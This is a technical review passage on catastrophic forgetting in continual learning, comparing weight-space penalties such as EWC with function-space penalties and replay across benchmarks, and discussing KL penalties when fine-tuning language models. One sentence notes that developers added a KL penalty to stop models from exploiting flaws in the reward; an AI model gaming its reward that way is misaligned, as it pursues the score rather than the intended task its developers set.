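The variance s² is mostly noise uncertainty when a penalty compares full predictive distributions, whereas FROMP's kernel and the variational methods divide by epistemic uncertainty. If a model estimates a constant from N observations with noise variance σ² and a flat prior, the epistemic variance is σ²/N. With σ = 1 and N = 100, moving the constant by 1 gives a penalty of 1/(2 × 0.01) = 50 when the squared change is divided by the epistemic variance. The divergence based on noise variance is 0.5 at each input, which also adds up to 50 over the 100 inputs. An error in σ therefore affects both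 penalties equally.

Suppose a model assumes a noise standard deviation of σ = 0.1, but fits so badly that its predictions miss the labels by about 1. The best noise variance is then about 1 rather than 0.01, so the penalty is 100 times too strong. The assumed σ implies that each observation is a precise measurement of the model's function, when most of the scatter comes from structure that the function cannot represent. The penalty therefore holds poor predictions in place as strongly as good ones and leaves little room to learn B.

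Tuning λ can correct an error in σ only if the error is the same everywhere. If the model fits one old task to within 0.1 and another only to within 1, a single σ of 0.1 gives the right penalty for the first task but one 100 times too strong for the second. Reducing λ enough to correct the second would leave the first almost unprotected.

Classifiers have no separate σ, so their overconfidence appears as probabilities that are too extreme. If the old network predicts 0.99 where the true rate is 0.8, moving the prediction to 0.8 lowers the average log loss on the old labels from 0.93 to 0.50, but the KL(old‖new) penalty for this correction is 0.18. Quadratic weight penalties are instead too weak against small changes to confident predictions, because the Fisher information nearly vanishes there, whether or not the confidence is justified.

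### One mean for two tasks

Kessler, Cobb and colleagues (2023), in *On Sequential Bayesian Inference for Continual Learning*, give an example in which the inference is exact and the model is wrong. The model has a single constant mean and a known noise variance σ². Observations from task 1 scatter around −1 and those from task 2 around +1. Each observation y_t updates the mean m and the epistemic variance v by Bayes' rule:

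```
1/v_t = 1/v_(t−1) + 1/σ²
m_t   = v_t ( y_t/σ² + m_(t−1)/v_(t−1) )
```

With 110 observations from each task, the estimate first settles near −1 and then climbs to about 0, which fits neither task. With 20 from task 1 and 200 from task 2, it ends near (200 − 20)/220 = 0.82, close to the larger task's mean. Kessler and colleagues conclude that a misspecified model can forget even when inference is exact. A mixture model with a separate mean for each task would fit both, but in continual learning nobody can check that the model suits tasks that have not yet arrived.

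The epistemic variance in the first equation depends on the number of observations but not on their values, so it shrinks at the same rate whether the model fits the data well or poorly. With σ = 0.5 and a flat prior, the standard deviation of the mean is 0.048 after 110 observations and 0.034 after 220. By then the estimate is about 30 standard deviations from the centre of either task, but a method that weights old predictions by epistemic uncertainty would still protect it strongly because its variance is so small.

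Comparing the model with the data does reveal the problem. When task 2 begins, its observations lie on average four noise standard deviations from the prediction of −1, which would almost never happen if the model were right. However, this model has no parameter that responds to these residuals.

A learned noise variance is such a parameter. Kessler and colleagues keep σ fixed, so the following illustration extends their example. Suppose σ = 0.5 within each task and the model fits both its mean and its noise variance to all the data. The fitted variance is 0.25 + 1 = 1.25 with 110 observations from each task, and 0.58 with 20 from one task and 200 from the other. The table gives the divergence, in nats, of the final predictive distribution from each task's own distribution, ignoring the small epistemic variance. For task 1 this is KL(old‖new).

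| Noise variance | 110 and 110: task 1 | 110 and 110: task 2 | 20 and 200: task 1 | 20 and 200: task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed at 0.25 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 6.6 | 0.07 |
| Learned | 0.8 | 0.8 | 3.0 | 0.17 |

In the balanced case, the divergence from the old predictive distribution falls from 2 to ½ log 5 ≈ 0.8. The mean is still 0, so the squared error on task 1 does not improve, but the predictive distribution is now wide enough to cover both tasks. Its density is highest around 0, though, where there are few data. A mixture of two Gaussians, one for each task, would have a divergence of about 0.63, almost all of it due to uncertainty about which task an observation comes from.

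The learned variance also weakens the penalty for changing old predictions when a third task arrives. Moving the mean by 1 adds 2 nats per old observation at the fixed variance and 0.4 at the learned one. The epistemic variance rises in proportion to the noise variance, to 1.25/220, but it still shrinks with every further observation and gives a standard deviation of only 0.075. Learning the noise variance therefore corrects the strength of the penalty, but epistemic uncertainty still does not measure misfit.

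Kessler and colleagues also argue that unequal task sizes cause forgetting in Bayesian neural networks. Their proof approximates the loss as quadratic and assumes that the best weights drift a little at every step. Drift alone makes the model discount old data, so the proof doesn't separate its effect from that of unequal task sizes. In the constant-mean model with unit noise, 110 observations from task 1 followed by 20 from task 2 give an estimated mean of about −0.69 without drift. With drift that adds a variance of 0.01 per step, the same data give about 0.73.

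### Accurate posteriors that did not prevent forgetting

Kessler and colleagues distinguished misspecification from another cause of failure, the approximation of the posterior. Variational continual learning with a single output head had done barely better than unprotected training on Split MNIST. They suspected that its crude Gaussian approximation was to blame, so they replaced it with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, a computationally intensive method that samples from the true posterior if it runs for long enough.

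Kessler and colleagues tested the method on a sequence of five two-class problems with two-dimensional inputs, using a network with ten hidden units. After each task they fitted a mixture of Gaussians to the sampled weights and used it as the prior for the next task. Sampling with all five tasks at once gave 100% test accuracy, so the network was not misspecified. But in sequence, the method failed to prevent forgetting. It was not much better than the single-head variational method and clearly worse than the multi-head version, whose advantage they attribute to the separate heads. A second toy problem gave similar results.

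They checked that the sampling had converged and that weights drawn from the mixture did as well on the current task as the original samples. They identify the weak point as the mixture, which can still give too little probability to regions of weight space that later tasks need. The experiment shows that passing on a posterior over weights is hard even with good samples and a small network, and that accuracy on the current task is a poor test of whether the mixture will make a good prior for the next one. It does not show that exact sequential inference fails in a well-specified network.

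Kessler and colleagues conclude that researchers should model how the data arise instead of refining posteriors over weights. Their method represents each class as a Gaussian in the network's feature space and updates the class means by Bayes' rule in closed form. Stored past examples keep the features useful for old classes.

### Two meanings of forgetting

Sanati, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Forgetting Is Everywhere*, prove that an exact Bayesian learner never forgets, even if its model is misspecified. This seems to contradict Kessler and colleagues, but the two papers use the word differently. For Kessler and colleagues, a model forgets when its performance on an old task falls. Sanati and colleagues ask instead whether the update rule loses information that the learner already had, and they test this without any real data:

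1. Record the learner's current predictive distribution.
2. For k steps, draw an output from the predictions of the learner as updated so far, and train the learner on it as if it were an observation.
3. Repeat this many times from the same starting point and average the resulting predictive distributions.
4. Measure the divergence between the recorded distribution and the average.

Data drawn from the learner's own predictions contain no new information for it, so on average they should not change its predictions. Sanati and colleagues call any divergence from this the propensity to forget.

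For exact Bayesian updates the divergence is zero, because averaging the posterior over data drawn from the model's own predictions gives back the prior. Suppose an unknown constant has a prior with mean 0 and variance 1, and is observed with noise of variance 1. The model then predicts an observation with mean 0 and variance 2. After an observation y, the posterior has mean y/2 and variance ½. Over the predicted values of y, the posterior means also have variance ½, and adding the two variances gives the prior variance of 1. This calculation uses no real data, so the theorem holds even for misspecified models.

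Gradient descent does not have this property. Suppose a learner stores only a point estimate of the constant and moves it a tenth of the way towards each observation. Each output it trains on is drawn using its latest estimate, so the variance of the estimate grows with every step. After 40 steps this variance is 40 × 0.1² = 0.4, and the averaged predictive variance is 1.4 instead of 1. The theorem requires exact updates, so it also does not cover the variational methods and Laplace approximations behind most function-space penalties.

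Sanati and colleagues trained copies of a network on their own sampled outputs and found forgetting in regression, classification, generative modelling and reinforcement learning, even when the data distribution did not change. In a small class-incremental problem, forgetting rose sharply at the task boundary. When they varied the optimiser's momentum and the network's size in a regression task, the settings that gave the most efficient training did not give the least forgetting.

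By this definition, the constant mean's move from −1 to 0 is not forgetting. Training on all 220 observations at once would give the same final value, since the order of the data does not affect the posterior. The loss on task 1 comes from the model, not from learning in sequence. Kessler and colleagues' wording hides this, but a comparison with joint training would have shown it.

The predictive definition also has weaknesses. It gives a perfect score to a learner that never updates and to a classifier that flips all its predictions at every step, a consequence that Sanati and colleagues accept. Because the test uses the learner's own samples, it cannot detect misspecification. One of Sanati and colleagues' thought experiments also fits awkwardly with the theorem. They say a network has forgotten if it can no longer recognise some images of the digit 4, because its predictions have changed,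 but the predictions of the Bayesian learner in Kessler and colleagues' example change just as clearly.

Performance on task 1 is the relevant measure for someone who needs that task to keep working, and the theorem does not guarantee it. The predictive definition is more useful for designing an update rule, because it distinguishes lost information from justified changes in predictions, which a fall in accuracy does not. Function-space penalties do not make this distinction either, since they penalise every change in the old predictions, including those that Bayes' rule would require. The strength of the penalty has to reflect how much data supported the old predictions, or it will discourage justified changes as well as harmful ones.

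### The Fisher information under misspecification

Misspecification also affects weight penalties, because the Bayesian argument for EWC treats the Fisher information as the Hessian of the old loss. For a network with squared-error loss and unit noise, the Hessian is the Fisher information plus the sum of each residual times its output's second derivative with respect to the weights. In the model with outputs w and w², the Fisher information at w = 1 is 1 + 4 = 5. The output w² has a residual of −0.5 and a second derivative of 2, which adds −1, so the Hessian is 4. Multiplying this difference of 1 by the weight change of 0.5 gives 0.5, the same gap as between the prediction-matching gradient and the true past gradient. To first order, using the Fisher information and matching predictions produce the same error.

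When the model fits the data poorly, the Fisher information still correctly measures how fast the predictions change, because the derivation of this result averages over the model's own outputs and doesn't use the labels. The poor fit only makes the Fisher information less reliable as an approximation of the old task's loss.

Using observed labels to estimate the Fisher information adds a larger distortion. In the constant-mean model with a mean of 0 and σ fixed at 0.5, the Fisher information and the Hessian are both 1/σ² = 4 per observation. The empirical Fisher is the mean squared residual divided by σ⁴, or 1.25/0.0625 = 20, which makes the penalty five times too stiff. With the learned variance of 1.25, all three equal 0.8.

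Peire, Li and Schuller (2026), in *Affect and Effect*, use such concerns to explain why weight penalties do poorly at recognising emotions from EEG, recordings of electrical activity in the brain. They treated each new person as a new task, and the signals are noisy and differ greatly between people. They tested EWC, Synaptic Intelligence and Memory Aware Synapses with a small convolutional network on the DREAMER (23 people) and SEED (15 people) datasets.

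On DREAMER, EWC improved backward transfer from −51.9 to −24.4 points and raised the average accuracy over the sequence from 38.8% to 44.0%. On SEED, backward transfer improved from −29.9 to −14.3 points, but accuracy rose only from 57.6% to 58.1%. None of the three methods significantly improved accuracy on people the network had not yet trained on. Part of the gain in backward transfer was artificial, because the penalty makes the network learn less about each new person, which leaves it less to forget.

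Peire and colleagues argue that the Fisher information is a poor proxy for the Hessian here, since the two agree only for a well-specified model that has converged. They take this from earlier work and did not measure the Hessian. They did measure the gap between the empirical and the true Fisher information, which became small with about 500 examples, and they attribute this to sample size. But with more data, the empirical Fisher approaches the true one only if the labels are distributed as the model predicts, so the agreement is, if anything, mild evidence against severe misfit on the data they used. Several other explanations fit their results at least as well, including conflicting gradients between people and penalties that accumulate until the weights can hardly move, both of which they observed.

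## Function-space and weight-space penalties compared

The EEG study tested only weight penalties, and the papers that introduced function-space methods often took baseline figures from earlier work. Several groups have since tested both kinds of penalty in the same set-up. In their class-incremental tests, weight penalties usually did little better than no protection, and function-space penalties did well only when they used stored past inputs. The gap between the two was much smaller in task-incremental tests. On pretrained models, a weight penalty has matched or beaten most of the specialised methods it was compared with.

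### Bayesian methods with a shared output layer

Kessler and colleagues compared their prototype method with earlier Bayesian methods in the class-incremental setting, using ten random seeds. Methods with a memory kept 200 examples per task. Final accuracy (per cent) was as follows:

| Method | Stored examples | Split MNIST | Split Fashion-MNIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| VCL | No | 33.0 | 32.8 |
| VCL | Yes | 53.0 | 61.1 |
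| HIBNN | No | 85.5 | 43.7 |
| FROMP | Yes | 84.4 | 68.5 |
| S-FSVI | Yes | 92.9 | 80.6 |
| Prototype method | Yes | 93.7 | 82.7 |

HIBNN is a weight-space Bayesian network with a richer prior. It has a separate output layer for each task and chooses between these layers using the entropy of their predictions. Its result on Split MNIST shows that a weight-space method can work without stored data, but its standard error on Fashion-MNIST was 20 points.

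VCL with stored examples had as many images as S-FSVI but scored 40 points lower on Split MNIST, with a standard error of 19 points. VCL uses its stored images only in a final update before prediction, whereas S-FSVI compares old and new predictions on them throughout training. The prototype method did as well as S-FSVI by training on stored and new examples together, with no penalty on changed predictions. Kessler and colleagues did not test plain replay, so their results do not show how much the function-space penalty adds to the benefit of storing images.

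Accuracy was far lower on colour photographs, and the training times differed enormously:

| Method | Split CIFAR-10 (%) | Training time | Split CIFAR-100 (%) | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FROMP | 48.9 | 24 minutes | – | – |
| S-FSVI | 50.9 | 12.3 hours | 20.0 | 10.4 hours |
| Prototype method | 55.8 | 6.4 minutes | 24.0 | 24 minutes |

The two-point difference between FROMP and S-FSVI on CIFAR-10 means little, since FROMP's standard error was 11 points. The times for FROMP on CIFAR-10 and the prototype method on CIFAR-100 are both 1,425 ± 28 seconds, so one of them is probably a copying error.

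This comparison is only partly independent. Kessler and colleagues invented the prototype method, and their co-author Rudner, who is also first author of the S-FSVI paper, ran the S-FSVI baselines. FROMP's results also vary between groups. With the same memory, Scannell and colleagues' figures for it are 5 points higher on Split MNIST and 10 points higher on Fashion-MNIST. Gaps of that size between methods are therefore weak evidence unless the same group ran both.

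### Why weight penalties fail most in the class-incremental setting

Van de Ven and colleagues ran many methods with similar networks. Almost all did well in the task-incremental setting, but many did considerably worse in the domain-incremental setting and worse still in the class-incremental one. On Split MNIST, as *Brain-inspired replay for continual learning with artificial neural networks* notes, the network has to learn a ten-way choice from two classes at a time, and nothing in the new task's loss stops the new classes' logits from rising on old images.

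A quadratic weight penalty hardly resists a large rise in the logit of a class that the old network considered very unlikely. Suppose a network trained on the first task gives an image of a zero the logits 5, 0 and −5 for the classes 0, 1 and 2, and training on the second task raises the logit for class 2 by 12. The network now classifies the zero as a two with 88% probability, and KL(old‖new) is 2.12 nats. The quadratic approximation gives only 0.003, because the Fisher information for that logit is p(1−p), where p is the old probability of class 2, about 0.00005. Multiplying the penalty strength λ by 650 would correct this one term but would also freeze the weights that every other prediction depends on. If the network adds output units only when new classes arrive, the penalty can't protect their weights, which have no old values.

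A function-space penalty anchored at the image of the zero directly opposes this change. Its gradient on the logit for class 2 would be 0.88, close to the maximum of 1. But computing that gradient requires an old image, or something like one.

Weight penalties can fail in the class-incremental setting even when the features are good enough for the task. *Continual Learning through Control Minimization* reported this in tests with a pretrained encoder.

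### Nineteen methods in one library

Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *LibContinual*, implemented 19 methods in one library and checked them against published results, most of which they reproduced to within two points. They then ran two harder class-incremental tests. In the first, the network saw each training image only once. The second used the classes of five data sets: CIFAR-10, MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, and two sets of house-number digits and printed letters. Each data set formed one task, or else the classes were shuffled at random across tasks. Final accuracy (per cent) for four of the methods trained from scratch was:

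| Method | CIFAR-10, one pass | CIFAR-100, one pass | Five data sets, one per task | Five data sets, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 10.0 | 5.3 | 26.2 | 28.7 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 26.6 | 9.2 | 39.8 | 54.9 |
| iCaRL | 42.8 | 16.2 | 81.2 | 81.8 |
| ER-ACE | 48.4 | 24.7 | 85.9 | 82.7 |

iCaRL combines stored examples with a penalty on changed predictions, and ER-ACE is a replay method designed for data streams. Learning without Forgetting beat EWC in all four tests, but both were far behind the two methods that stored images.

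Shuffling the classes raised Learning without Forgetting's score by 15 points and EWC's by 2.5, less than EWC's standard deviation. The choice of anchors probably explains this, as it did in Li and Hoiem's test with handwritten digits. Learning without Forgetting uses the new task's images as anchors, and a shuffled task contains digits, clothing and photographs like those in the earlier tasks. EWC uses no anchors, so this resemblance doesn't help it.

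Li and colleagues also compared methods at equal extra memory. EWC and Learning without Forgetting remained the least accurate, while iCaRL's accuracy on CIFAR-10 rose from about 35% with 4 MB to over 90% with 100 MB. At one byte per colour value, 100 MB holds about 32,500 of the 50,000 training images, so iCaRL with that much memory is close to joint training.

EWC's poor results may partly reflect how researchers compute the Fisher information. On CIFAR-100 split into ten equal tasks, Li and colleagues measured 44.9% for Learning without Forgetting, averaging the accuracy after each task. By the same measure, Liu and Chang reported 27.9% for EWC and 46.0% for EWC-DR, their version with reversed logits. The comparison is rough because Learning without Forgetting was tested on ResNet-32 and the other two on ResNet-18, but EWC-DR may be about as good as Learning without Forgetting when neither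 stores any data.

### Eighteen methods on radar signals

Rabie, Panagamuwa and Kyriakopoulos (2026), in *Overcoming Catastrophic Forgetting*, compared 18 methods at recognising radar signals. The data had 54 signal types in ten tasks, and the network was a one-dimensional ResNet-18. They tuned the methods on four separate tasks and then averaged over six runs with different task orders. Methods with a memory kept 5,120 signals in total. The scores below are F1 scores (per cent), which combine precision and recall, averaged over classes:

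| Method | Task-incremental, one pass | Task-incremental, five passes | Class-incremental, one pass | Class-incremental, five passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 21.2 | 25.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| EWC | 51.3 | 59.3 | 0.4 | 0.9 |
| Synaptic Intelligence | 51.3 | 57.3 | 0.7 | 1.0 |
| Learning without Forgetting | 52.8 | 67.0 | 4.5 | 8.3 |
| Replay with labels | 59.1 | 67.3 | 33.1 | 40.5 |
| Replay with labels and a KL penalty | 61.7 | 71.9 | – | – |
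| Joint training | 68.1 | 73.0 | 69.8 | 72.5 |

In the task-incremental setting with five passes, Learning without Forgetting beat EWC by about eight points and matched replay without storing any signals. It forgot more than EWC, with backward transfer of −11.1 points against −1.2, so its advantage came from learning the new tasks better. FROMP's advantage over EWC on Split CIFAR also came from learning new tasks better. With a single pass, Learning without Forgetting and EWC were within 1.5 points of each other, less than the variation between runs.

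In the class-incremental setting, EWC scored the same as no protection against forgetting. Learning without Forgetting scored higher, but still too low to be useful in practice. The best of the 15 methods tested scored almost 30 points below joint training.

### Stored inputs and the form of the penalty

Rabie and colleagues also added and removed single components of the leading methods. Adding a KL penalty on the stored signals to plain replay raised the task-incremental score by 2.6 points with one pass and 4.6 with five. In the class-incremental setting, adding the same kind of penalty to one replay-based method and removing it from another changed the score by about 2 to 4 points. Replaying stored signals with their labels had raised the class-incremental score by 33 to 40 points over no protection. Most of the class-incremental gain therefore comes from having old inputs at all, and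 a smaller but consistent part comes from matching old predictions on them.

How a method uses its stored inputs also matters. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's Gradient Episodic Memory (GEM) uses stored examples only to correct gradient steps that would raise the loss on old tasks. It was the best published method in the task-incremental tests, but in the class-incremental setting with one pass it scored 2.4%, against 32.4% for replay from the same kind of buffer. Rabie and colleagues attribute this to GEM never training the classifier on old and new classes together. iCaRL does have a penalty on predictions, but it scored 28.8% with five passes, against 40.5% for plain replay, because it learned each new task poorly.

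A weight-space penalty can sometimes make better use of memory than stored data. *Layers Matter* (2026) compared EWC with replay on Split CIFAR-100, using buffers of 500, 2,000 and 6,200 images. The largest buffer takes about as much memory as EWC's stored weights and Fisher values for a small convolutional network. EWC beat replay at every buffer size on that network, but replay beat EWC at every size on two deeper ResNets. Adding 500 stored images to EWC raised accuracy from 55.5% to 59.3% on one ResNet and from 45.3% to 50.5% on the other, but made almost no difference on the small network.

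Several comparisons mix the effect of the penalty with the effect of storing data. VCL without a memory differs from S-FSVI both in its penalty and in storing no images. *Continual Learning through Control Minimization* mixes the two effects as well when it compares EWC with Dark Experience Replay, which has 200 stored samples. A clean test would give a weight penalty, a function-space penalty and plain replay the same stored examples. Daxberger and colleagues' ImageNet test came close. The form of the penalty probably matters most when few examples are stored, since in Buzzega and colleagues' tests the advantage of storing logits over labels nearly vanished with a large buffer.

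### Stable predictions with collapsing weights

A penalty on predictions does not control what happens to the weights, and this could make later tasks harder to learn. Zhu and Jin (2026) measured this in *Why Do Neural Networks Forget* using the effective rank of a matrix, exp(−Σ p_i log p_i), where p_i is the i-th singular value divided by the sum of all the singular values. Two equal singular values give an effective rank of 2, while values of 0.9 and 0.1 give 1.38. A low effective rank means the layer works in only a few directions.

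Researchers trained four kinds of network without protection against forgetting, with Learning without Forgetting, and with replay from a 2,000-example buffer. Without protection, the effective rank of the hidden activations in a fully connected network on Split MNIST fell from about 45 after the second task to about 12 after the fourth. Learning without Forgetting kept it steady and replay increased it. But the effective rank of the weights kept falling under Learning without Forgetting, in some layers faster than without protection, whereas replay slowed the fall.

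Zhu and Jin conclude that collapse drives forgetting, but their evidence is a correlation, and one of their networks does not fit it. Their convolutional recurrent network had low activation rank under every method, yet it forgot less than the fully connected one when neither had protection. The accuracies on CIFAR-100 are also hard to reconcile with the class-incremental setting they describe. A network that classified only the latest of 20 equal tasks correctly would score 5%, but their unprotected networks scored about 20%, and Learning without Forgetting reached nearly 60% on a ResNet-18. They did not test a weight penalty, so their results do not show whether EWC would preserve the rank of the weights any better.

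### EWC on low-rank adapters

The strongest recent evidence for weight penalties comes from Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Weight Regularization for Low-Rank Continual Learning*. They started from a large pretrained vision transformer and trained only low-rank adapters. These leave each pretrained weight matrix W frozen and learn an update UV, the product of two thin matrices. Their loss for a new task is

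```
L(U, V) = L_new(U, V) + (λ/2) Σ_ij F_ij [(UV)_ij]²
```

F is the diagonal Fisher information of the full weight matrix W, accumulated over tasks. After each task, the method adds the adapter's product UV to W, adds the new Fisher values to F, and starts again with a fresh adapter, so memory doesn't grow with the number of tasks.

An earlier method penalised U and V separately, which is inaccurate because only their product affects the network. If an entry of the update is u·v, the pairs (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) give the same update. But with importance values of 1 for u and 4 for v, the separate penalties would total 5 for the first pair and 16.25 for the second, leaving out the factor λ/2. On CIFAR-100 split into ten tasks, accuracy was 83.0% with no penalty, 86.4% with separate penalties and 87.9% with a penalty on the product.

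The rivals were seven methods for pretrained models, which learn prompts or specially constrained adapters. All the tests were class-incremental, with ten tasks each except for five on DomainNet. Final accuracy (per cent) was:

| Method | CIFAR-100 | DomainNet | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapters, no penalty | 83.0 | 69.8 | 64.9 | 40.0 |
| Adapters with EWC | 87.9 | 73.5 | 72.9 | 59.9 |
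| Best specialised method | 87.7 | 71.3 | 78.7 | 57.6 |
| Joint training | 92.8 | 76.8 | 81.7 | 65.0 |

EWC had the highest accuracy on three of the four benchmarks. On the fourth, ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renderings of objects, it scored below five of its seven rivals, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to a reduced ability to learn new tasks. EWC also did slightly better than other adapter methods on a sequence of five text-classification data sets. It averaged 76.4% against 75.0% on the language model T5-large, and 63.1% against 60.3% on a one-billion-parameter Llama model.

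These tests show that weight penalties are competitive with prompts and specialised adapters, but they do not compare weight penalties with any function-space method. Learning without Forgetting would have been the obvious one to include, since it also needs no past data and can be applied to adapters.

The benchmarks also test only weakly for the usual class-incremental failure, in which new classes displace old ones. Complete displacement over ten equal tasks would give about 10% accuracy, but the adapters with no penalty kept 83% on CIFAR-100. On ImageNet-R, accuracy with no penalty was 64.9% here and 28.1% in Wiest's similar test. Some difference between the two set-ups must therefore matter more than the penalty, which added about 36 points in Wiest's test and eight here.

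### Memory, computation, privacy and tuning

In the table, the figures for EWC, Learning without Forgetting and replay come from the radar comparison, where the network takes up 14.8 MB. The adapter figures come from Zheng and colleagues, and the FROMP and S-FSVI figures come from Kessler and colleagues' CIFAR-10 test. Times can be compared only within the same source.

| Method | Extra memory | Computation | Past data kept | What needs tuning |
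|---|---|---|---|---|
| EWC | 44 MB for old weights and Fisher values | About 1.2 to 2 times unprotected training | None | λ |
| EWC on adapters | 24 GB of GPU memory in training, against 18 GB without the penalty | 1–3% longer than without the penalty | None | λ |
| Learning without Forgetting | 15 MB for a copy of the old network | About 1.2 to 2 times unprotected training | None | λ, temperature |
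| Replay with a KL penalty | 20 MB for 5,120 signals and their old outputs | About 1.5 to 2 times unprotected training | Yes | λ, temperature, buffer size |
| FROMP | 200 images per task and kernel matrices | 24 minutes | Yes | τ, choice of examples |
| S-FSVI | 200 images per task, mean and variance of each weight | 12.3 hours | Yes | Prior, number and source of anchors |

The memory that EWC used in the radar test could store about 11,000 more signals, so weight penalties don't necessarily need less memory than function-space penalties. For a large pretrained model, ordinary EWC triples the memory needed for the weights, so Zheng and colleagues restrict training to adapters.

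If privacy rules forbid keeping past data, replay, FROMP and S-FSVI with stored anchors cannot be used, however accurate they are. Rabie and colleagues recommend Learning without Forgetting in that case, but warn that it reached only 8.3% in their class-incremental test. With a pretrained model, EWC on adapters is another option.

Tuning effort is harder to compare because few papers report it. Zheng and colleagues used a λ of 10⁷ on all four image benchmarks, although they had tried values from 10 to 10¹⁰ on two of them. The best λ also depended on how they estimated the Fisher information. It was 10⁷ with observed labels and 10⁵ with the exact calculation on 500 examples, which gave slightly higher accuracy (88.3% against 87.9%). Searching for λ on the full sequence of tasks requires data from all of them, which a network in continual use does not have. The radar comparison avoids this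 problem by tuning on separate tasks, so its results better indicate how each method would perform in use.

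## Matching predictive distributions when language models are fine-tuned

A language model predicts a probability distribution over the next token (a word or a piece of one), given a prompt and the text so far. Fine-tuning trains a pretrained model further on a narrower set of examples, so the "earlier task" is everything the model learned before. The pretraining text is usually unavailable or too large to replay, and nobody has a complete list of the abilities to protect. But the old model can still supply predictions for any text.

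### Old predictions, one token at a time

Write p(· | x, y_<t) for the probabilities of the token at position t, given the prompt x and the tokens before it. The divergence between two models' distributions over whole responses is a sum over single tokens:

```
KL(old‖new) = E_{y ~ old} Σ_t KL( p_old(· | x, y_<t) ‖ p_new(· | x, y_<t) )
```

A drift of 0.01 nats per token adds up to 1 nat over a 100-token response. Each anchor input is a prompt plus a partial response, so a method must also choose where the partial response comes from, which isn't an issue for image classifiers. KL(old‖new) over whole responses uses partial responses sampled from the old model, and KL(new‖old) uses ones sampled from the new model. A method can also use text from people or another model, with either order of the divergence at each token.

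Storing the old predictions is impractical. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the predictions for 1,000 responses of 500 tokens would consist of 75 billion numbers, about ten times the number of weights in a seven-billion-parameter model. Keeping a frozen copy of the old model takes less storage.

Explicit penalties on changed predictions are common in reinforcement learning, which samples responses from the model, scores them with a reward, and raises the probability of those that score well. Developers often subtract a multiple of KL(new‖old), measured on the new task's prompts, from the reward. Like Learning without Forgetting, this penalty uses the new task's inputs as anchors. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) reports that developers introduced it to stabilise training and to stop models from exploiting flaws in the reward, and then observed that it also reduced forgetting.

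### Reinforcement learning against supervised fine-tuning

Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to predict responses written by people or other models. Shenfeld and colleagues compared it with reinforcement learning without an explicit penalty. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct, a small language model, on mathematics problems, chemistry questions and calls to software tools. They also trained OpenVLA, a seven-billion-parameter robot-control model, to pick up a can in simulation. For reinforcement learning, the language model used GRPO, which samples a group of responses to each prompt and rewards each one relative to the rest of its group. The robot model used REINFORCE with a baseline to normalise the rewards. The reward depended only on whether the answer was correct or the robot completed the task. For supervised fine-tuning in mathematics and chemistry, the responses came from stronger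 models, DeepSeek R1 and GPT-4o, and were filtered for correct final answers.

Shenfeld and colleagues measured forgetting in the language model with six unrelated benchmarks of common sense, knowledge, truthfulness, instruction following and programming. For the robot, they tested opening and closing drawers. With both reinforcement learning and supervised fine-tuning, the balance between new learning and forgetting depends on the learning rate and batch size, so they trained dozens of models and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach. With reinforcement learning, old abilities stayed nearly constant as accuracy on the new task rose. With supervised fine-tuning they fell, most steeply when the new task was mathematics, where even small gains came with substantial forgetting. Supervised fine-tuning on chemistry still showed the trade-off in larger Qwen models, with 7 and 14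 billion parameters.

Supervised fine-tuning and GRPO differ in who writes the training text and in whether wrong answers affect training. A chemistry experiment compared four methods to separate these two differences. A model trained only on its own correct answers forgot about as little as one trained with GRPO. A model trained on other models' correct and incorrect answers forgot about as much as one trained with supervised fine-tuning. In this experiment, training on the model's own samples therefore seems to be what reduced forgetting. But supervised fine-tuning on text from a model already trained by reinforcement learning matched the trade-off of reinforcement learning, which suggests that forgetting depends on the distribution the model learns, regardless of how it learns it.

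### Which changes predict forgetting

A broad search over possible causes of forgetting would take too much compute with language models, so Shenfeld and colleagues used a small three-layer network instead. They trained it on 500 handwritten digits and 500 clothing images. For digits, any label of the right parity counted as correct, so a 4 could be labelled 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. They then fine-tuned the network on the digits alone and measured its accuracy on the clothing. By using many learning rates and checkpoints during training, they obtained about 500 runs for each of five methods.

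For each measure of change, they fitted a quadratic curve to forgetting and recorded R², the share of the variation that the curve explains:

| Measure of change during fine-tuning | R² |
|---|---|
| KL(old‖new) on new-task inputs | 0.96 |
| KL(new‖old) on new-task inputs | 0.93 |
| Total variation between predictions | 0.80 |
| Euclidean distance between predictions | 0.56 |
| Weight change, weighted by the Fisher information | 0.58 |
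| Weight change, spectral norm | 0.58 |
| Weight change, sum of absolute values | 0.34 |
| Change in hidden activations, Euclidean | 0.55 |
| Change in hidden activations, sum of absolute values | 0.52 |

Both KL divergences predicted forgetting much better than any weight distance, but the Euclidean distance between predictions did no better than the Fisher-weighted weight change. The choice of distance therefore mattered as much as the choice between weights and predictions. The Fisher-weighted change was the best weight measure, but it did worse than a KL divergence on new inputs even though its Fisher information was averaged over inputs from the old task. One likely reason is that its quadratic approximation fails for large weight changes, which may have occurred at learning rates of up to 0.001.

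The value of 0.96 applies only to this small network. The same kind of fit gave 0.71 for the language models, which Shenfeld and colleagues attribute partly to noise in estimating the divergence and the accuracy. Forgetting and divergence both grow during training, which raises any such correlation, but this cannot be the whole explanation, because weight changes also grow during training and predicted forgetting poorly. The table omits the divergence on the old inputs, which a function-space penalty with stored anchors controls, so it is unclear how much accuracy is lost by using new inputs instead.

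Shenfeld and colleagues also explain why reinforcement learning keeps the divergence small. Suppose the old model gives three correct answers probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.1, and a wrong answer 0.2. Sampling from the model and keeping only correct answers gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.375 and 0.125, in the same proportions as before. Of all distributions that are always correct, this one has the smallest KL(new‖old), at log(1/0.8) = 0.22 nats. If a human demonstrator always gives the third correct answer, supervised fine-tuning moves towards a distribution with a divergence of log(1/0.1) = 2.3 nats. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that reinforcement learning with a yes-or-no reward converges to the closest correct distribution, under conditions that neural networks do not generally meet.

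The proof concerns KL(new‖old), whereas the best predictor was KL(old‖new). KL(old‖new) is infinite for any model that never gives an answer to which the old model assigned some probability, so it cannot be the quantity that a perfect solver minimises. But both orders select the same proportions among the correct answers. The small network forgot less with supervised fine-tuning on labels drawn in those proportions than with reinforcement learning.

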